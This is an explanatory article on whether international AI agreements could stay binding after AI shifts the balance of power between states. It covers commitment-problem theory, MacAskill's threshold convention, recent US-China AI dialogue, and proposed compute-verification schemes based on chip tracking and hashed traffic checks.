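# How international AI agreements could stay binding after a shift in power

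## Why might an AI agreement stop binding after it is signed?

In an international AI agreement, two or more states accept limits on how they develop or use artificial intelligence, or promise to share what it produces. Proposals range from a ban on letting AI start military attacks to a cap on the computing power that anyone may use for a single system. While any such agreement is in force, AI may make one signatory far stronger than the rest. Nobody could then hold that state to the limits it accepted when it was one power among several. Most older treaties faced this problem only in a milder form.

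### What holds a state to a treaty

Inside a country, a court can order a firm to keep a contract, and officials can seize its property if it refuses. No comparable authority exists over states. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto either. In 1986 the International Court ruled that the US had broken international law by supporting armed rebels against the government of Nicaragua. The US rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

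States keep most of their treaties, often because the terms suit them. A country that wants its airliners to land abroad follows the common rules of air traffic whether or not anybody is watching. States also have reasons to keep treaties they would rather break. A state that breaks a shared limit can expect the others to break it as well, and a government with a record of broken promises gets worse terms next time. Other states can also apply pressure, from trade sanctions up to war.

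Reciprocity, reputation and pressure all depend on what other states can give or withhold. A state that needs nothing from the others and no longer fears them has only its own interest as a reason to comply, and that interest may have changed since it signed. If both sides foresee this, the deal may fail before anyone signs it, a problem political scientists call a commitment problem.

Treaty law offers only limited help in keeping an agreement binding. The main text is the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China is a party to it. The US signed but never ratified it, though it treats much of it as customary law. The convention's central rule is that the parties to a treaty in force must perform it in good faith, with no exception for a party that has grown stronger.

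Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party commits a material breach when it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If the treaty is between two states, the injured state may then suspend or end it. This remedy does little for the injured state after a large shift in power. Suppose two states cap the size of the AI systems they train, and one breaks the cap and pulls far ahead. The other may then lawfully train larger systems too, but that doesn't help much if it can no longer catch up.

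A leading state might be able to leave an AI agreement without violating it. Many arms control treaties have a withdrawal clause, which lets a party leave after giving notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, six months after giving notice. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, and tested a nuclear device in 2006.

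The power shift itself would probably not be a legal excuse. The Vienna Convention allows a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances only under narrow conditions, one of which is that the parties did not foresee the change. States that write a treaty because they expect AI to upset the balance of power have plainly foreseen it. The law therefore favours the weaker parties on this point, though that may not help them much without anybody to apply it.

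### How AI could change the balance

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do. Building and running AI takes compute, or processing power, which engineers measure in operations (FLOP) or in chips. Training produces model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. Governments worry about theft because anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model, so a copied file can carry most of the value of a very expensive project.

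An intelligence explosion usually means a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. The first state to go through one might gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against all others and to keep that position. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, takes this possibility seriously. One note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers what follows if the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

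An AI agreement can stop binding the leading state, meaning the party that others expect to gain the most power from AI, once that state becomes strong enough that complying would hurt it more than anything the others might do to it for breaking the agreement. An economic or military lead that is modest compared with the more dramatic forecasts, and far short of world domination, could be enough.

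### A convention at the threshold

In the same series, Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes a plan for the moment when power shifts. He expects AI to speed up technological development on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, perhaps compressing a huge number of political problems into a few months or years. He calls this period the intelligence explosion, and he wants states to hold a convention just as it begins.

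The first step is to define a threshold for AI development. A panel of leading experts would decide when AI has crossed it, guided by technical benchmarks, AI investment figures and macroeconomic indicators. The US would commit in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month after the panel's declaration. It would host the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and refrained from aggressive acts such as stealing model weights. MacAskill mainly has the US, some European countries and China in mind.

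The delegates would draft treaties on matters that have little or no regulation today, such as new weapons of mass destruction, claims to resources in space, the rights (if any) of digital beings, and limits on further AI development. The treaties would also cover how to preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill expects that the US would still make the main decisions, for reasons of political feasibility. He compares the process with the founding of the UN, whose charter, he writes, was almost entirely an American text.

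The plan depends heavily on the date of the threshold. If it comes too early, politicians will not believe that anything unusual is near, and AI will be of little help with the drafting. If it comes too late, one country may already have far more power than all others. MacAskill wants the convention to meet while conventional threats are still effective. His examples include theft of model weights or algorithmic insights, refusal to supply essential equipment, and even nuclear retaliation.

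MacAskill argues that the front-runner has reasons to join a pause even when it could take everything by charging ahead. A US lead of significantly more than a month would survive the pause. Joining would also lower the risk that rivals steal the model weights, interrupt the supply chain or strike first, and today's political leaders have reason to feel uneasy about an upheaval they cannot predict. He concedes that the plan might fail if the lead is only a few months. The plan suits an intelligence explosion that ramps up over months or a small number of years. In a much faster one, power could shift before the delegates met, although an agreement made in advance could at least start the pause immediately.

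MacAskill raises the objection that the results of his proposed convention "will not have teeth", because the US will soon afterwards have all the power anyway. The same objection applies to nearly every AI treaty. The threats that make the convention attractive to the US fade once the month-long pause in development ends. Leverage of this kind can secure good terms, but it cannot ensure that they are still honoured five years later.

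MacAskill has two replies. The first is that the US may choose to follow the agreements even if it does not have to. His arguments elsewhere in the note make this more plausible. He argues that political leaders act on ideology as well as narrow national interest, and that whatever the US gave up would come out of enormous gains in wealth. A very rich state might keep a promise that costs it a small part of its wealth. Still, the reply is a forecast about the character of future governments, including ones that did not sign, and a weaker state deciding whether to pause has no way to check it.

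MacAskill's second reply is that the negotiators could write in "guarantees of continued enforceability" and mechanisms to provide it. Enforceability here means that breaking the agreement is either impossible or leaves the violator worse off. His one example is an agreement to conduct further AI development through an international collaboration. He does not say how the collaboration would stop its strongest member from leaving with the weights and the chips, and he does not specify the other mechanisms. Forethought says in its summary of the proposal that it is unclear whether enforcement would work in practice, and it presents most of the series as unfinished work that it does not currently plan to pursue.

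Earlier treaties are only partly reassuring. MacAskill responds to the complaint that the League of Nations and the UN were both fairly toothless by arguing that narrower treaties have done much better, citing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the agreement that founded the World Trade Organization. These are good evidence that states can keep specific bargains for decades. They are weaker evidence about AI, because AI could make one party too powerful for the others to constrain, which no party to the Montreal Protocol expected of refrigerants.

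In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of the Forethought note pointed out that most leaders do not believe in an intelligence explosion, so some might make larger concessions, assuming they will never have to honor them. That would make the treaty easier to sign but harder to keep if the explosion came. MacAskill also mentions spreading the AI supply chain across the globe so that no country gets far ahead. If states stayed roughly equal, their agreement would not have to survive a shift in power.

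### What governments have agreed so far

Actual diplomacy is a long way from a binding AI agreement. Chinese and American officials held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed on a continuing dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. She also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's director of science and technology policy, who wrote that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

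Even a hotline for reporting serious AI incidents needs agreed rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. 玉渊谭天, a social media account with ties to China's state broadcaster, argued in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the mechanism cannot remain an oral promise and that the two sides should settle, among other things, what happens when one of them fails to report.

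Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there is no published text to hold either side to. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had publicly explained how compliance would be monitored. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found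 no further details of what these would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

The two governments scheduled the next round of their official dialogue for 27 November, according to a Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Bessent had said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that his remarks did not make clear whether the incident channel was working yet. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

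Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve the US-China talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel that VOA covered that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, each government can imagine itself leading in the future. Each would then gain from binding the other and have a motive to avoid being bound itself.

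On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Like the understandings with China, it gives no state a way to enforce anything against another.

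A treaty with real limits would need additional mechanisms. Candidates include inspections, sanctions, assets that the parties hand over in advance, AI systems that refuse unlawful orders, and a jointly owned AGI project. Most of these could do some good among equally powerful states, but they also have to work later, when the leading state is far ahead, the others can no longer hurt it much, and it has to give up a lot to keep its promise. A mechanism still works at that point if the leading state cannot break the agreement, or would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

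## Why does a shift in power undo a promise?

War is destructive, so for almost any war there is a settlement that would have left both sides better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. He gives two reasons. One is that governments know more about their own strength and resolve than others do, and have reasons to bluff. The other is the commitment problem, which can block a settlement even when both governments see that it is better than war. The same reasoning applies to a treaty on AI, where the party that expects to fall behind must decide whether to accept limits now in return for promises about the future.

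### Why full information does not help

Fearon's main case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it still can. In his model, the two states divide something of value in each period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand everything except the little its rival could still expect to get by fighting. It can promise to ask for less later, but no court will enforce that promise, so the only concession it can guarantee is a larger share today. Even if the rising state gives up everything there is to divide this period, the declining state may do better by fighting now.

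In this model, the declining state attacks to avoid the terms it would have to accept in peacetime a few years later, even if it does not fear an invasion.

In the model, each government knows how strong the other is and will be, what the other wants, and that both would like to avoid the losses of a war. Better intelligence or franker summits would not help if they only confirmed what the declining state already knew. Its problem is that the rising state will be able to demand more and will gain by doing so, whatever its present leaders feel about their promise. Inspectors can verify that a state is complying with an AI treaty this year, but not what it will do once it no longer has to comply.

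Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind surprise attacks, long civil wars and coups. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts a lot in a short time, roughly when the amount one side could secure by force grows in a single period by more than the two sides together save by not fighting.

Powell also showed that a deal is possible even when the prize cannot be divided. This bears on AI because only one state can have a decisive strategic advantage, so the prize may look indivisible and war may seem hard to avoid. The two sides could draw lots with the same odds that a war would give them and avoid the losses of fighting. They could also agree that whoever gains the advantage first will share the proceeds. Such deals fail because neither side can rely on the other to honour the result. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which is cheaper than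 a lawsuit but of little use if the losing party can ignore the ruling.

### A worked example

In a simple example, a leading state and its rival share a flow of benefits worth 1 per year. Both value a benefit next year at 0.9 times the same benefit today (a discount factor of 0.9), so the whole flow from now on is worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of the flow and give the winner the rest for good. The rival would win a war today with probability 0.5, but next year AI will make the leading state so strong that this probability falls to 0.05 and stays there.

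If the rival fights today, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. If it waits, the best it can get this year is the entire flow, worth 1. From next year on, the leading state has to leave it only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04 a year, the value of a nearly hopeless war, and those payments are worth 0.4 in total. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.36, and the rival fights. If *p* is the rival's chance of winning today, *q* its chance after the shift, *d* the share that war destroys and *δ* the discount factor, the rival fights whenever

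$$(p - \delta q)(1 - d) > 1 - \delta$$

The left side, 0.364, is well above the right side, 0.1. The result also depends little on who makes the demands. In this example the rising state makes them, as in Fearon. If the declining state made them, as in Powell, it would keep 0.24 per year after the shift instead of 0.04. Waiting would then be worth 3.16, still less than 4.

Suppose that the rival gets the whole flow in the first year and can count on a fixed share after the shift. A share of one third would be enough to remove its motive for war, since 1 + 0.9 × 3.33 = 4. If it got only half the flow in the first year, it would need about 0.39 a year afterwards. The leading state would gain too, because its two thirds from next year on are worth 6 today, against the 4 it could expect from a war.

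Next year, however, the leading state can do better than two thirds. By going to war it could expect 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76 a year, about 0.09 more than the deal gives it. It probably wouldn't need to fight, because if it threatens war and the rival gives in, it can take as much as 0.96 a year, a gain of about 0.29. If victory were certain and involved no losses, the gain would be the full third. A penalty of 0.1 a year would therefore deter the leading state from going to war to escape the deal, but not from threatening to. To deter threats as well, the penalty has to exceed 0.29 a year, or about 2.9 years' worth of the entire flow if it comes as a single loss.

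A penalty fixed in today's terms also shrinks relative to the gain from breaking the deal as the economy grows. Suppose other states could impose a loss of 0.6 a year, about twice what is needed. If the flow grows by 3 per cent a year, the gain overtakes that loss after about 24 years. If it grows by 30 per cent a year, which an intelligence explosion might bring, this takes less than three years. A penalty set as a share of the economy would keep pace, unlike a fixed sum of money or an existing stock of chips.

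Maintaining a threat is also expensive. Powell points out that a state may attack because permanent deterrence would cost it more than one war. He quotes President Eisenhower's worry in 1953 that the indefinite cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". States that planned to make an AI leader keep its promise by threatening it would have to pay for that threat every year.

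The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. In this model, the rival would not fight if its chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in six equal yearly steps, because the leading state could give it enough of the flow each year to keep the peace, starting with 94 per cent. If the fall took five years, even the whole flow would not be enough in the first year. An agreement that slowed AI development could therefore ease the commitment problem that threatens it, provided the slowdown held.

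The terms of an agreement can also cause a shift in power. A state that pauses its AI development, or exports chipmaking machines, gives up some of its future bargaining strength. Fearon's example is Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns believed he would use them to press for more, and their refusal led to the Winter War. Powell calculates that a concession like this makes war unavoidable only if it changes the chance of victory sharply, by at least 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth of what is being fought over. Governments may be able to avoid such sharp changes by trading concessions in small steps.

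### Binding a government that has not taken office yet

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this literature to the US. They ask how the US could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. It would need to make a credible commitment, which is a promise its adversaries believe it would keep once it had that advantage.

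One of the two obstacles they distinguish is the power shift problem, which is that a promise has to hold in a world very different from the one in which the government made it. A state's good behaviour under today's constraints is weak evidence of how it will behave once it has outgrown them, and a fine that looks enormous now may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer.

The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change. In game theory, a state's type is the set of its characteristics that others cannot observe. Here, it means how much the state's leaders would want to exploit a decisive advantage. Most models treat type as fixed, but elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps more readily as absolute power comes within reach. Regular diplomacy can help a little by giving a rival some chance to notice when the other government's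 aims are changing.

According to Patell and Guest, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is smaller than the harm of war now divided by the harm of being dominated by that state later. If domination were ten times as bad as war, that chance would have to be below one in ten. A treaty on AI might have to last through many four-year American presidential terms.

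Their calculation assumes that a state that turns aggressive will exploit its advantage. It would not if the penalty exceeded anything it could gain. Negotiators who want an agreement to last should therefore make the penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive government that might plausibly take office, even if the current one seems trustworthy.

### Four kinds of costly signal

A government loses nothing by giving a private assurance, so governments that want to be believed look for signals that involve some loss. Patell and Guest use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek, which sorts these signals by when the state bears the loss and whether its later conduct affects that loss.

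| Signal | When the state pays | What it pays if it keeps its promise | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Nothing | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk cost | Now | The full cost | Mobilising troops in a crisis |
| Installment cost | Later | The full cost | Upkeep of a military base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Less, because it recovers some or all of the cost | Assets that a third party holds in escrow |

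Sunk costs are a poor way to demonstrate restraint, as another illustrative example shows. Suppose the US would lose 2 units in a preventive war, and dominating its rivals would be worth 5 units to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would give up as much as 2 units to avoid the war. The aggressive government would give up as much as 7, because peace saves it 2 and lets it gain 5 later. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive government would therefore deter the restrained one first, so a rival that sees the US make the sacrifice learns nothing about which kind of government it faces.

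Installment costs fail for the same reason. The state owes them whether or not it later attacks, so they give it no reason not to attack, and an aggressive government will readily accept them.

A sunk cost can be informative in an ordinary crisis. A government can show that it is willing to fight by mobilising its army, because a bluffing government may not think the expense worthwhile. When a government wants to show restraint instead, the incentives are reversed, because the government with the worst intentions has the most to gain from winning its rivals' trust.

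Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because what a state loses depends on how it acts. In Patell and Guest's model, even an aggressive government keeps its promise if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. These signals usually don't reveal a government's character either. The exception is a government that refuses to tie its hands because it is so worried about losing its lead that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. But a treaty partner that can rely on the penalty has little need to know the other side's character.

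The easiest way for a state to tie its hands is to stake its reputation, but reputation counts for less once the state no longer needs the others. Patell and Guest think the US would still have some reason to keep its promise, because it might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt that this is enough by itself. Reducible costs are material, so they don't depend on anyone's disapproval, but they must be large enough to matter to a vastly richer state.

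### Laws that restrain the leading state from within

Domestic law has an advantage over foreign pressure because its force doesn't depend directly on how strong other countries are. Patell and Guest suggest several American reforms that would constrain a president by making a surprise attack more politically damaging.

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often used force without asking it. Under the War Powers Resolution, they must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally end hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers avoided these limits by arguing that the 2011 air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities and that the 2018 strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. A new law could require the president to consult Congress before any first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent or limit retaliation.

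Its drafters would need to make sure it covers AI-enabled first strikes, which might involve no soldiers and be over within hours. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and that last, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. Congress did not enact that bill or similar ones from 2021 and 2023.

Patell and Guest's other proposals would reduce secrecy. The Pentagon keeps its most sensitive weapons work in Special Access Programs, and the defence secretary can restrict information about some of them to a few senior members and staff of congressional committees. Patell and Guest would end that option for weapons that come out of AI research. They would also narrow the exceptions that let a president inform only eight congressional leaders of a covert operation, or inform Congress at some unspecified time afterwards. These changes would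 make it harder for the executive branch to prepare an attack without anyone outside it knowing. Patell and Guest warn that such reforms could backfire by leading rivals to think AI weapons are close.

A foreign government would probably find these laws only mildly reassuring. Congress can repeal them, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country profited. AI could also shift power inside the country. A president needs many people's cooperation to wage a conventional war, and some of them may refuse. MacAskill worries about democracies in which machines replace soldiers and police, and a president with such automated forces would have less to fear from a hostile Congress. If China were the leading state, it would have no independent legislature to restrain its leaders.

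### How likely is the hardest case?

The worked example assumes that the rival is certain about the coming shift in power. Patell and Guest regard this as the hardest case for an American promise and think the real one may be much easier. It is far from clear that AI can give any state a decisive strategic advantage. To gain one over a nuclear power, the leading state would have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. The advantage might also be temporary. If rivals expect to catch up eventually, a guarantee only needs to protect them until then.

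A rival with this kind of doubt needs less assurance. Suppose the rival in the example is unsure whether its position will collapse next year, and that without a collapse it will keep getting what a war is worth to it today. It then fights only if it thinks the chance of collapse is above about 19 per cent. Suppose it gives even odds to each of three steps: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the US will get one if it is, and that the US would then exploit it. The chance of collapse is then 12.5 per cent, so the rival stays at peace without any guarantee. If its estimate were somewhat above 19 per cent, fairly modest assurances could be enough to keep it at peace.

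An agreement that rests on doubt may not last, though, because evidence about AI keeps arriving. Powell observes that war sometimes becomes more likely as governments learn more about each other. Britain made concessions to Germany in the 1930s while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and grew less willing to accommodate him after he occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia. A state that accepted an AI treaty because it doubted the forecasts could likewise become less accommodating when the forecasts started to come true.

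Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict over AI is. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a world in which rivals answer any bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence. Patell and Guest place Zachary Burdette and colleagues (*Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, 2025) at the skeptical end of the debate.

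In 1914, German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not have made a believable promise to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger. But Fearon does not think this fear caused the war by itself, since Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that wanting to fight a rival before it grows stronger is rarely enough to start a war.

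A low risk of preventive war is good for peace but not necessarily for an AI treaty. A rival that would never attack has less bargaining power before the shift, so the leading state has less reason to offer it guarantees. The rival can still refuse to pause its own development or share its technology, but it may then get no worthwhile agreement.

AI might also weaken the commitment problem. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative forum post, suggests that AI systems controlling weapons could follow fixed rules indefinitely, and so provide the enforcer that states have always lacked. A commenter replied that the risk of losing might become intolerable as the stakes rise, and that the contest could end in war before anyone reached such a deal.

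### Have leading states bound themselves before?

Powerful states have sometimes accepted limits that nobody could force on them. G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, argued in *After Victory* (2001) that the victors of major wars do this out of self-interest. In 1945 the US was far stronger than its allies, and until 1949 it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It could have tried to dominate its allies or withdrawn. Instead it helped build institutions such as the UN, the International Monetary Fund and later NATO, which gave weaker states a say and made American policy more predictable to them. In return, those states accepted an order that largely suited the US.

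Ikenberry calls this strategic restraint. A leading state needs less coercion when others accept its leadership. An institution is also hard to dismantle once many governments have built their plans around it, so it can preserve some of the leader's advantages after the leader's power declines. Ikenberry thinks democracies are especially good at strategic restraint because foreigners can follow their debates and lobby their officials.

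A state that leads in AI will want to prepare for decline only if it expects its lead to fade. In 1945 American officials could assume that Europe would recover and that other countries would eventually build nuclear weapons, but a government that expects a permanent decisive strategic advantage has no decline to prepare for. The US also wanted allies against the Soviet Union and needed their bases, soldiers and markets. A state whose AI systems could do most of the world's work and fight its wars might need very little from other countries.

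The postwar institutions did not bind the US very tightly either. It kept a veto in the Security Council. By 1971, its promise to exchange dollars for gold had become too expensive. President Nixon suspended the promise that year without consulting the other countries whose monetary system depended on it, and the weaker states had little choice but to adapt.

Ikenberry's argument still supports negotiating early, while the leading state cannot tell how long its lead will last and may accept limits as insurance.

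## Could the parties tell whether someone was cheating?

A state that stops at an agreed limit has to worry that its rival is secretly continuing. If it cannot check, it may reject an AI treaty that it would otherwise want. Verification, which means checking that the other parties follow the agreed rules, can therefore determine which treaties are possible. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, gives the example of the late Cold War, when new ways of checking missiles helped the superpowers conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

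### Why inspectors would start with chips

AI progress depends on compute, data and algorithms. Data and algorithms are information, and an engineer can memorize a good algorithm and take it elsewhere. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity.

AI chips also come from very few places. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors at a few sites could therefore track most new AI chips from the day they leave the factory.

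Without a rival's help, a government can use satellite images and spies to estimate roughly how many data centres the rival is building and how much power they use, but these methods reveal little about what the chips are computing. A data centre that runs models for customers one week could train a forbidden model the next. To rule that out, the verifier needs the cooperation of the state it is checking. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists some facts that verifiers could establish with such cooperation now or soon, including how much compute a developer has, where it is, and how much of it goes into training.

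Several proposed treaties therefore set their limits in compute. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set a numerical cap, banning training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The loosest cap is a thousand times the strictest. The proposal with the strictest cap would also require monitoring of clusters with about 16 or more Nvidia H100 chips, the number in two ordinary servers.

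### Three tasks for an inspectorate

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break the agreement must be under control. An inspectorate would have to prevent misuse of monitored chips, bring newly made chips under monitoring, and find hidden chips.

They think the technical means are sufficient to detect cheating with monitored chips. The chips would sit in known buildings with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters on the power supply and network cables. If doubts remained, the chips could stay off, because one switch can cut the power to a whole site. The inspectorate would track each new chip from fabrication to installation, refuse transfers to unmonitored places by default, and halt production at any factory it could not track.

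This verdict covers only the engineering. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, and they do not work out how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. An inspectorate with the technical means to switch off a data centre also needs the host government to give it access.

### How to check a declared workload

Suppose a company declares that it uses one of its clusters only to answer customers' questions with an approved model. A rival government, the verifier, wants proof, but the host state does not want to show its rival the model weights, the code or the customers' messages. The openness that proves compliance can also make a state less secure, a problem Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. They regard it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

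*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a way around it. MIRI is a Californian group that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. The same file always gives the same hash, in practice any change gives a different one, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A host that hands over a hash today can therefore prove next year which file it had, without showing anyone the file in the meantime.

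The check would work as follows:

1. The verifier installs taps on the cables that connect a group of AI chips with the outside world. When a customer's question comes in and an answer goes out, the tap converts all the passing traffic into hashes.
2. The hashes travel to the verifier through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the host receives an identical copy. The host recalculates them from its own records to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else. It keeps the underlying data.
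3. At some later date, the verifier picks hashes at random and challenges the host to account for them. The host feeds the original data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room contains at least three small computing clusters: one that the host trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one that a third party trusts.
4. Each cluster checks that the data match the hashes and then runs the declared model again on the same question. If the declaration is true, the same answer should come out. Software also checks whether the model is on the approved list and whether the use is a permitted one.
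5. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result leaves the room, for instance a list of the hashes that passed.

The verifier never sees the question, the answer or the weights. A host that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the challenge outright. If the second run gives a different answer, the host may have lied or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with each other, nothing leaves the room until someone investigates.

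With three clusters, the two governments don't have to rely on a chip they both trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible between rivals. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing how it treats the silicon, and that this is hard to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's design, both sides must trust only simple optical components, such as the fibre splitter, which is two strands of glass fused together.

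Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a share *p* of the host's records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one false record is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one record in a thousand is false. The verifier then needs 3,200 checks for a 96 per cent chance of catching the host, however many records there are in total. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the same number of checks has a 27 per cent chance of success. Because the chance of detection depends on the share of records that are false, a host whose computing capacity grows tenfold can hide a violation ten times as large in the same share of its records.

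The host could also hide messages in traffic that looks innocent. Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway for the edge of the data centre that removes hiding places such as spare fields in network packets and the exact timing of their departure. The gateway aims to keep the results of a secret computation from getting out, but it does not stop the computation itself.

The worst remaining leak is through the AI's answers. Repeating a computation on other hardware can produce tiny differences, and if the verifier tolerates them, the host can hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (a word or part of one). At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

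The remedy is to make every rerun exact. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the host logs a few details, such as the type of chip, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together. So far he has a proof of concept on a small model. A second design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, measures how well a permitted computation predicts each output, since less information can be smuggled out in an output that is easier to predict. Both designs could eventually use zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs of a claim that reveal nothing else. These would make the isolated room unnecessary, but they are still slow. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a proof for a single pass through a fairly small language model took more than 13 minutes.

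False alarms could be as troublesome as leaks. A hash might fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray. The checks will deter much less cheating if the host can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but a treaty under which the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach will not last long. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a sequence of increasingly intrusive investigations that would reliably establish whether the cause was error or malice. He does not yet have such a procedure, and designing one is arguably as much a political problem as a technical one.

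### How ready are the methods?

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that the upfront cost of taps at the outer boundary is less than 0.01 per cent of the cost of the data centre. It is harder to monitor the much heavier traffic between chips, which matters for checking training runs. Cankaya and colleagues published a design for the complete gateway in 2026. It still needed testing in practice, but they thought a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification mechanisms warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. It adds that the science of evaluating AI models is still at an early stage, so a rule about what a model can do is harder to check than a rule about how much compute went into it.

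*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification. Each would produce its own evidence, so a party that cheated would have to get past all six. The study is a working paper from RAND, an American think tank, and had not been through formal peer review.

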